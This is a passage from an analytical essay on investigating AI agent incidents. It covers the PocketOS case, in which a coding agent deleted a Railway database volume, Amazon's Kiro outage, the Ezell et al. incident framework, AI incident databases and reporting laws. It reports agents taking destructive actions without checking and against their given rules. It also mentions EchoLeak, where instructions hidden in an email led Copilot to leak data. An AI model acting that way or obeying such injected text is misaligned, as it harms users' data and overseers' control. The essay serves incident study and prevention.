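Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that customers had 48 hours to undo deletions made through the API, as they already did for deletions made on the dashboard. It also delayed the deletion of backups. Crane had instead asked for a confirmation that an agent could not complete by itself, such as a text message to a human. O'Reilly objects that APIs exist for automation, and that customers who want a human to approve each step have to build that themselves. The undo period avoids this disagreement because it lets scripts run without interruption and protects the data whether a person or an agent sent the command.

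The repair caused a smaller problem. In August, in *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), a customer complained that every method of deletion reported success but the volume remained. Railway's support bot explained that the volume was in its 48-hour wait, which nobody could shorten. This safeguard against accidental deletion had meanwhile led the customer to ask staff for a risky manual deletion, with a warning not to touch the live volume in the same project.

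Abdelwahab wrote that the issue "can't happen moving forward". That is fair for this one command, but an agent with the same token and access to the database could still overwrite its records, and a delay on deleting volumes would not bring them back. Railway also promised to review how customers choose a token's permissions. In September, Railway made isolated virtual machines for coding agents available to all customers (*Changelog #0308*, 2026), though it did not present them as a response to PocketOS. These machines would keep an agent away from stray files on a developer's laptop, but customers can connect them to the private network where their databases run.

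### Interviewing people and examining agents

Much of the Howie process needs no change. Somebody without a stake should lead the investigation, which did not happen here, since the two fullest accounts came from Crane and Railway. The investigator should still build timelines from several points of view and send a draft to the people involved, in this case at PocketOS, Railway, Cursor and Anthropic. The investigator can also still interview those people. ServiceNow's *Did you know Jer from PocketOS came to K26?* recounts how a contributor who felt that the news coverage had skipped the details asked Crane to share his screen and walk through what happened.

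Interviewing does not work with the agent as it does with people. Crane asked it why it had deleted the volume, and it produced the text he called a confession. According to the text, the agent had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, had not read Railway's documentation, and had broken the rules it was given. News reports quoted the text as an explanation.

A language model's explanation of its own actions after an incident is weak evidence of the process that led to them. A person asked what they saw during an outage can draw on memories that appear in no log, such as a graph that looked odd. A language model generates new text from the question and whatever record of the session is still in its context. If asked to explain a disaster, it will tend to produce text that reads like an account of one, whether or not that account matches the process that led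 to the command. O'Reilly noticed that the model's answer implied careful reasoning that had not been evident during the operation.

*Bad Vibes* goes further and argues that an agent can no more confess than a beetle walking across a keyboard. This is reasonable as a point about guilt, but dismissing the agent's text as evidence would discard claims that an investigator can check. The session log can be checked for whether the agent opened Railway's documentation before the deletion, and the instructions for whether they included a rule against destructive commands. The investigator should treat the text as a list of leads. Human testimony needs checking too, because people rebuild their memories after learning the outcome, though they usually have some memory of the moment to start from.

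So records have to do more of the work: the full instructions, every command and reply, the files the agent read, the permissions it held, and the exact version of the model. They also allow something that no interview can offer. An investigator can set up a harmless copy of the situation and run the same agent in it many times, then take away the token or reword the instructions and see what changes. The number of runs matters. If an agent deletes the volume once in 200 attempts, the chance that 50 attempts will show no deletion at all is

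0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78

A team that tested such an agent 50 times would therefore have more than a three in four chance of seeing nothing wrong, and might declare it safe.

### A framework for agent incidents

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) give the fullest proposal for which records to keep. They sort the causes of an agent's incident into three groups. System factors are features of the agent that stay the same wherever people use it: its training data and feedback, its training methods, its standing instructions (the system prompt), and its scaffolding, the ordinary code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors are specific to the occasion: the task, the tools and the information available. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent observes, understands, makes decisions or carries out actions. They stress that these labels describe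 behaviour and do not imply a human-like mind.

Applied to PocketOS, the framework produces questions that Crane's post and Railway's account leave open.

| Group | Question about PocketOS | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Did training favour removing an obstacle over asking for help? Why did Cursor's advertised guardrails not stop the command? | System prompt, scaffolding logs, model version, history of changes |
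| Contextual factors | What exactly was the task? Which files and tokens could the agent reach? | User's instructions, files read, the token's powers, Railway's documentation |
| Cognitive error: understanding | Did the agent treat the volume as belonging only to staging? | Reasoning traces, commands and replies |
| Cognitive error: decision-making | Did it consider asking Crane first? | Reasoning traces, commands and replies |

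Reasoning traces are the text that many models write while working towards an answer. They are better evidence than the confession because the model wrote them before it acted. But Ezell and colleagues warn that a trace does not always match the reasoning that produced the action.

Investigators also have to be quick, because developers may not keep logs for long. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and under agreements with some business customers it kept nothing. Ezell and colleagues want developers to store full logs for an initial period and to extend that period if an investigation begins. They also want longer storage for agents that handle money or have access to users' accounts.

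Their example of EchoLeak shows how little anyone can conclude without such records. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by emailing hidden instructions. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether the model had mistaken the instructions for a genuine request or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. Those two failures would need different fixes.

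Ezell and colleagues name human factors and systems safety as their sources, not LFI. Their approach resembles LFI because both grew out of the study of people and machines, LFI through resilience engineering. Like LFI, they hold that the last mistake before an accident has earlier causes in design and circumstances. They accept that one factor may fit two groups, and advise analysts to choose whichever helps them find a useful change.

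The two approaches differ first in purpose. Ezell and colleagues want to identify causes, and they use the phrases "chain of causes" and "root cause analysis", the latter partly because it appears in European rules. LFI practitioners would worry that analysts will fill in the categories and stop, as people do with a post-mortem template. Analysts could also end an inquiry at "cognitive error", as people do at "human error", although Ezell and colleagues say that such errors arise from the other two groups.

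A more serious gap is that the framework has no group for organisations. The aviation scheme that the paper cites as a model, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, has "organizational influences" as one of its four levels. The framework's three groups centre on the agent, and have no obvious place for what Railway did with the report of 13 April, or for why its staff could not promise a recovery that eventually took half an hour. An investigator could use the framework to decide what to collect about the agent, but would still need LFI's questions for everyone else involved.

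### "User error, not AI error"

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that engineers in Amazon's cloud division had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes the previous December. According to the report, Kiro deleted and recreated an environment, which interrupted a service for 13 hours. Amazon publicly blamed "user error, not AI error".

Amazon's reasons were that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, which it called an access control problem; that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts; and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand.

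These reasons show that the permissions were a contributing factor, and probably the easiest one to change, but they don't rule out the agent's choice as another, as the slogan does. If either tighter permissions or a milder repair by the agent would have saved the environment, then the outage required both the broad permissions and the agent's choice. "User error" also leaves out how the engineer came to have those permissions and who had expected them to be narrower. PocketOS was similarly surprised by what its token allowed.

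The comparison with other tools deserves to be taken seriously because it can be tested. A person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment. Repeated trials could show whether experienced engineers, given the same task, would choose to do so as often as the agent does. Amazon was well placed to run those trials, but it also sells Kiro, which gave it a motive to prefer one answer. It then improved on its statement by introducing compulsory peer review for access to production systems, which treats the event as a weakness in how the organisation works and not as one engineer's mistake. The label "AI error" would have been no better, since it would have drawn attention away from the permissions.

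### A laboratory's review of itself

AI laboratories also publish reviews of their own failures. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that three separate, overlapping bugs in the systems that run Claude had intermittently lowered the quality of its answers between August and early September. Anthropic serves Claude on three kinds of hardware, each of which needs its own adjustments. Willison's commentary, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, quotes the review and praises its detail.

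The review is strongest in explaining why the problem was hard to detect. Users were complaining, but Anthropic's evaluations did not pick up the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited when engineers could look at users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, which made it harder to examine the examples they needed. These details explain how competent people could miss a fault for weeks. They also show an organisational trade-off that a list of the three bugs would have hidden. The privacy controls slowed the engineers but protected users, which complicates the case for keeping fuller logs.

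Anthropic writes less about decisions, with one exception. Its engineers had earlier put in a workaround for a fault in how the model picks its next word. They removed it in August because they believed they had fixed the root cause, which exposed a deeper fault. An LFI reviewer would want to ask those engineers why their first explanation had seemed complete. The postmortem describes the code at length but includes little about who was unsure, who raised doubts, or how staff weighed users' complaints against test results that looked normal.

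It is also a review of the software around a model, where engineers can find and correct a faulty line of code. The PocketOS incident would have been harder to review because the model's own behaviour was one of the contributing conditions. By the time Railway published its account, Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic, the two companies most likely to hold records that could show why the agent acted as it did.

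## What AI incident databases can and cannot teach

After an incident like PocketOS, few people outside the companies involved can question the staff or read the logs. Most have to rely on an AI incident database, a public collection of reports of harm or near harm linked to an AI system. Two prominent examples, the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the monitor run by the OECD (an intergovernmental economic organisation), depend heavily on news reports.

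### How the two databases work

Sean McGregor began the work that became the AIID in late 2018, with aviation as a model. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2021) credited a shared record of past accidents with much of the improvement in air safety, where deaths per passenger mile had fallen 81-fold since 1970. McGregor wanted people to consult the AIID before building something. For example, a risk officer at a social network about to launch automatic translation could search for "translate" and find a case in which software mistranslated "good morning" as "attack them" and police arrested the user.

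Anyone can submit a report, often a news article, to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide whether it describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) puts the database's size at 6,173 reports by May 2026. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to decide whether an event qualifies by asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Any contributing factor passes such a test, and the guide accepts that the AI need not be the only or main cause. Editors then write a neutral description of about 500 characters (roughly 80 words), without ruling on whether the allegations are true.

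The OECD automates most of this. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps as they stood in 2025:

1. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. About 1,000 of these events concern AI.
2. A small language model discards events that look irrelevant. A larger one labels the rest as incidents, where harm occurred, or hazards, where it plausibly could have.
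3. The models classify the individual articles too, and the most common label wins.
4. Another model writes the summary and fills in the categories, using three articles from different outlets.
5. For four days, the system adds new articles to the entry.

The AIID also hosts several classification schemes, because its editors assume that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. One, from a Georgetown University research centre, sorts incidents by harm. Another records a system's goals, its methods and the technical causes of its failure. By 2024, annotators had applied the first to 214 of more than 750 incidents and the second to 188. MIT runs a tracker in which a language model classifies the AIID's reports and lists possible causes. The model is much faster than human annotators, but it has only the same reports to work from.

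### PocketOS as a database entry

The OECD entry on PocketOS names the tools involved and records the deletion. An engineer who had never considered that such a deletion could happen would learn something useful. But the explanation is only five words long ("after misinterpreting a routine task") and leaves out the forgotten token and the design of Railway's API.

The entry also contains mistakes. Its summary describes significant data loss but does not mention that Railway restored the data two days later. It lists PocketOS, which serves car rental firms, under real estate, perhaps because the model associated "rental" with property.

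Mistakes like these are likely to last, because the model writes the summary when the entry first appears. If a newspaper publishes a better account weeks later, the system will probably treat it as a separate event. An LFI investigator would use the entry to find the articles, and would still need the session log and interviews at all four companies.

The most useful warning came on 13 April, when another Railway customer deleted the wrong volume. Nobody reported that an AI agent was involved, so neither database would count it as an AI incident, even with better software. An engineer who searched only for AI incidents would have missed it.

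### What researchers have learned from the records

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents and found four recurring problems.

- **Timing.** In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm helped officials wrongly accuse families of fraud. Nobody can say exactly when the algorithm entered the process or when the harm to the families ended.
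- **Repetition.** One flaw in a popular chatbot can harm thousands of people in nearly the same way, and editors have to decide whether that is one incident or thousands.
- **Diffuse harm.** YouTube's software allegedly recommended videos about election fraud mostly to people who already doubted the result. This may have harmed society without clearly harming any one viewer.
- **Missing facts.** Outsiders often cannot learn how a system was configured, and sometimes the developer has no record either. Compulsory reporting would reduce this problem without removing it.

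Annotators also disagreed about how to classify the same incident. Clearer definitions and examples reduced the disagreement but did not end it.

Critics, including Turri and Dzombak in *Why We Need to Know More*, a 2023 study of incident documentation, had already argued that news reports contain too little technical detail to help developers avoid repeating a mistake. Richards, Benn and Zilka accepted this criticism in *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) and asked who takes responsibility after an incident, a question for which news reports are more useful.

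One study covered all 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) as of March 2025, with 4,743 reports, and included a closer analysis of the 48 incidents for which editors had recorded a public response. Knowing who was responsible did not seem to make a response more likely. Many incidents drew little or no formal response even though a large technology company had both built and deployed the system, while deepfakes by unknown people led to the strongest demands for new laws. The study also found tentative evidence that organisations received more substantial responses than individual users did, such as a formal investigation instead of a blog post.

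Forty-eight cases is a small sample, and journalists choose which incidents to cover. But news reports are fairly direct evidence of what a company said in public, while their accounts of how a system failed are usually second-hand.

OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts coverage into 14 themes and tracks how attention moves between them. A rise in one theme could mean more harm, more use of AI or more interest from journalists. McGregor's 2026 presentation separates the first two using the example of driverless cars, which are getting safer per mile even as more of them are on the roads.

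In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (July 2026), Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues compared the definitions, categories and reporting forms in use and found little consistency. They think sets of categories with different purposes can coexist, but legal definitions must eventually agree because they determine what companies must do. They also note that automatic monitoring misses many incidents. In one study of AI cloud services, people reported 38.3% of the incidents.

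### Proposals for better records

Most proposals for improving AI incident records come from aviation and systems safety. They resemble LFI's ideas, and a few cite researchers whose work LFI draws on.

AI incident databases could keep narrative accounts alongside fixed categories. The American aviation database that inspired McGregor does this, adding the full report once investigators finish. Categories make incidents easy to count, while a narrative can show how several conditions combined. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which gathered the views of 23 experts on security incidents involving agents, adds that there may be "no single truth" about an event. LFI reviewers build several timelines for much the same reason. The paper also warns that detailed reports could leak private data and attract attackers, so a public narrative may have to leave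 things out.

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) come closest to LFI's view of causes. They argue that accidents arise from a combination of contributing factors and may have no single root cause. They rely mainly on the engineer Nancy Leveson's work on systems safety. They also cite Dekker and Woods, two of Allspaw's advisers, on how people and automation work together. For post-mortems, they draw on Google's version of reliability engineering.

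The AIID's technical scheme already allows several causes per incident. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, reported an average of 3.78 technical causes per incident for the first 41 incidents. Annotators marked just over half of all their labels, including those for goals and methods, as "potential" instead of "known", which is an honest way to handle outsiders' guesses. But the scheme, like that of Ezell and colleagues, has no place for organisational causes.

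*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends Leveson's Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST), which could fill this gap. In CAST, investigators map who or what controls each part of a system and look for the control actions that made it unsafe. Analysts have applied it to the Boeing 737 Max and the 2008 financial crisis, so it can cover much more than faulty components.

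Near misses are the largest untapped source of lessons. News reporters seldom hear about them, so few reach the AI Incident Database. An older classification on the database lists 41 incidents that caused harm, 15 near misses and 44 that were unclear. By contrast, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), which studied reporting in nine American industries, cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm.

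The AIID's rules further limit which events it includes. An event counts as near harm if a worker cuts the power to a dangerous robot, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. This is sensible for a public database, which would otherwise fill up with reports of safeguards working as intended. However, it excludes much of what Safety-II researchers would want to study.

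Companies could collect such cases themselves. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls for easy ways to report near misses and workarounds, and for protecting people who raise concerns. It cites Leveson, the psychologist James Reason, and Weick and Sutcliffe, who study organisations that run dangerous technology reliably. Their work is closely related to resilience engineering but separate from it. Wei and Heim also favour near-miss reporting, and cite Cook in passing on the risks of complexity.

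Readers will learn little from these records about why an incident happened unless somebody investigates after the report arrives. Richards and colleagues give the example of a study by Carl Macrae, who identified 24 sources of risk behind the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car, some of them organisational and cultural. Macrae could do this because official investigators had published detailed reports, and most incidents in the AI Incident Database have nothing comparable.

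### Candour and accountability

If a company keeps an honest record of how its product hurt someone, that person's lawyer can use the record as evidence against it. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) blames this legal risk for the failure of the AIID's original plan, in which companies and governments would share their own incident data. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending.

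McGregor proposes joining companies' legal and engineering departments. Staff would collect incidents internally, and the company's lawyers would turn them into engineering requirements without adding to its liability. McGregor also calls for "blameless incident reporting", taking the idea from aviation rather than LFI.

The proposal might persuade a nervous company to write something down, which is better than nothing. But a requirement such as "limit what tokens can do" is only an action item, and engineers who receive it without an account of the incident will not learn why the old arrangement seemed reasonable. Kroll and colleagues list "findings routed through legal/PR" among the signs that an organisation suppresses bad news. The proposal would also add nothing to the public databases, and could make it harder for an injured person to find out what happened.

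The word "blameless" can mean protecting employees from punishment or protecting companies from liability, and the case for the first does not show that the second is justified. LFI advocates protecting an engineer who admits to a mistake, because the engineer usually did not design the system and, without the threat of punishment, has little to gain from hiding its faults. A company, however, decides how much to spend on safety and profits from spending less, so the prospect of paying damages gives it a reason to be careful.

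There is some evidence that accountability prevents harm. Wei and Heim cite a study of American laws that made companies report data breaches to state attorneys general. Identity theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1%, possibly because companies became more careful.

Wei and Heim suggest separate channels for learning and enforcement, since few systems serve both and the two purposes call for conflicting designs. A good example of a learning channel is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also describes. Pilots and others report to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and with some exceptions the regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

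NASA also runs a similar programme for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, which shows that the design alone does not ensure participation. Participation could be low in AI too, because developers compete fiercely and share little technical information, and few of their employees belong to unions, which help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes. Removing names may not conceal which company was involved, because so few companies build the most capable models that readers might recognise one from the incident alone.

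Separating learning from enforcement also doesn't settle whom the enforcers will blame. The death that Macrae studied happened in 2018, when an Uber test car hit a woman with a bicycle. Official investigators produced the material for a list of 24 risks, but prosecutors still charged the person nearest the accident, the safety driver, with negligent homicide.

*Beyond Training (2026)* reports a proposal by the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis to separate incident reporting under EU law from liability and to create independent investigators. It is difficult to decide what the separation should protect. A workable rule would protect what people tell investigators, but not logs, contracts and earlier warnings that already existed. Railway's staff could then explain in confidence who had known about the off-site copies, and a customer suing over lost bookings could still demand the deletion log.

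Under that rule, an injured person could not use an employee's admission, which is sometimes the only proof that a company knew of a danger. The rule would be easier to defend if companies also had to keep good records, as Ezell and colleagues propose for AI agents.

### What the law makes companies report

The new reporting laws in California, New York and the EU belong mainly to the enforcement channel. Sidhu and colleagues give the definitions for all three, and the deadlines for California and the EU. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) gives New York's deadline and revenue threshold, and the start dates for the New York and California laws.

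| Law | What companies must report | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control of a frontier model or from theft of or tampering with its weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same kinds of incident, at developers with annual revenue above $500 million | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
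| EU, AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law. Applies to high-risk systems | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | 2 August 2026 |

The PocketOS incident would probably not have qualified under any of these definitions. Nobody was hurt, and the EU does not class a coding agent at a car rental software firm as a high-risk system. Only the American definitions include something like a near miss. Under those, a developer must report a model that uses deception to get around its controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, if the behaviour materially increases catastrophic risk.

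The laws require little of what an LFI review would produce. California's definition and deadlines, and the definition New York borrowed, determine which events a company must report, but do not require an account of how those events made sense to the people involved. The European Commission's draft template goes further. It includes the questions "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?", and the company gives the definitive root cause later in a final report. A company could answer both questions by naming a software fault. It could also attach a full investigation, but the questions do not call for one.

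Short deadlines are reasonable for a first warning, and a later report gives investigators time. The form of that later report matters more for learning. If its writers had to state what staff had known beforehand and which earlier events resembled this one, they would find it hard to leave out Railway's deletion of 13 April.

The EU has also separated the duty to report from the duty to keep records. Its 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). Pustozerova and colleagues still give 2 August 2026 as the start of Article 73, but the amendment postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems. These now begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

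The rules that define a high-risk system are in the same chapter as the postponed requirements, so a company could argue that Article 73 has little to apply to until those requirements take effect. The duty to keep logs for at least six months is also in that chapter, so even if regulators reject the argument, a company might have to report a serious incident more than a year before the Act requires it to keep the logs that might explain it.
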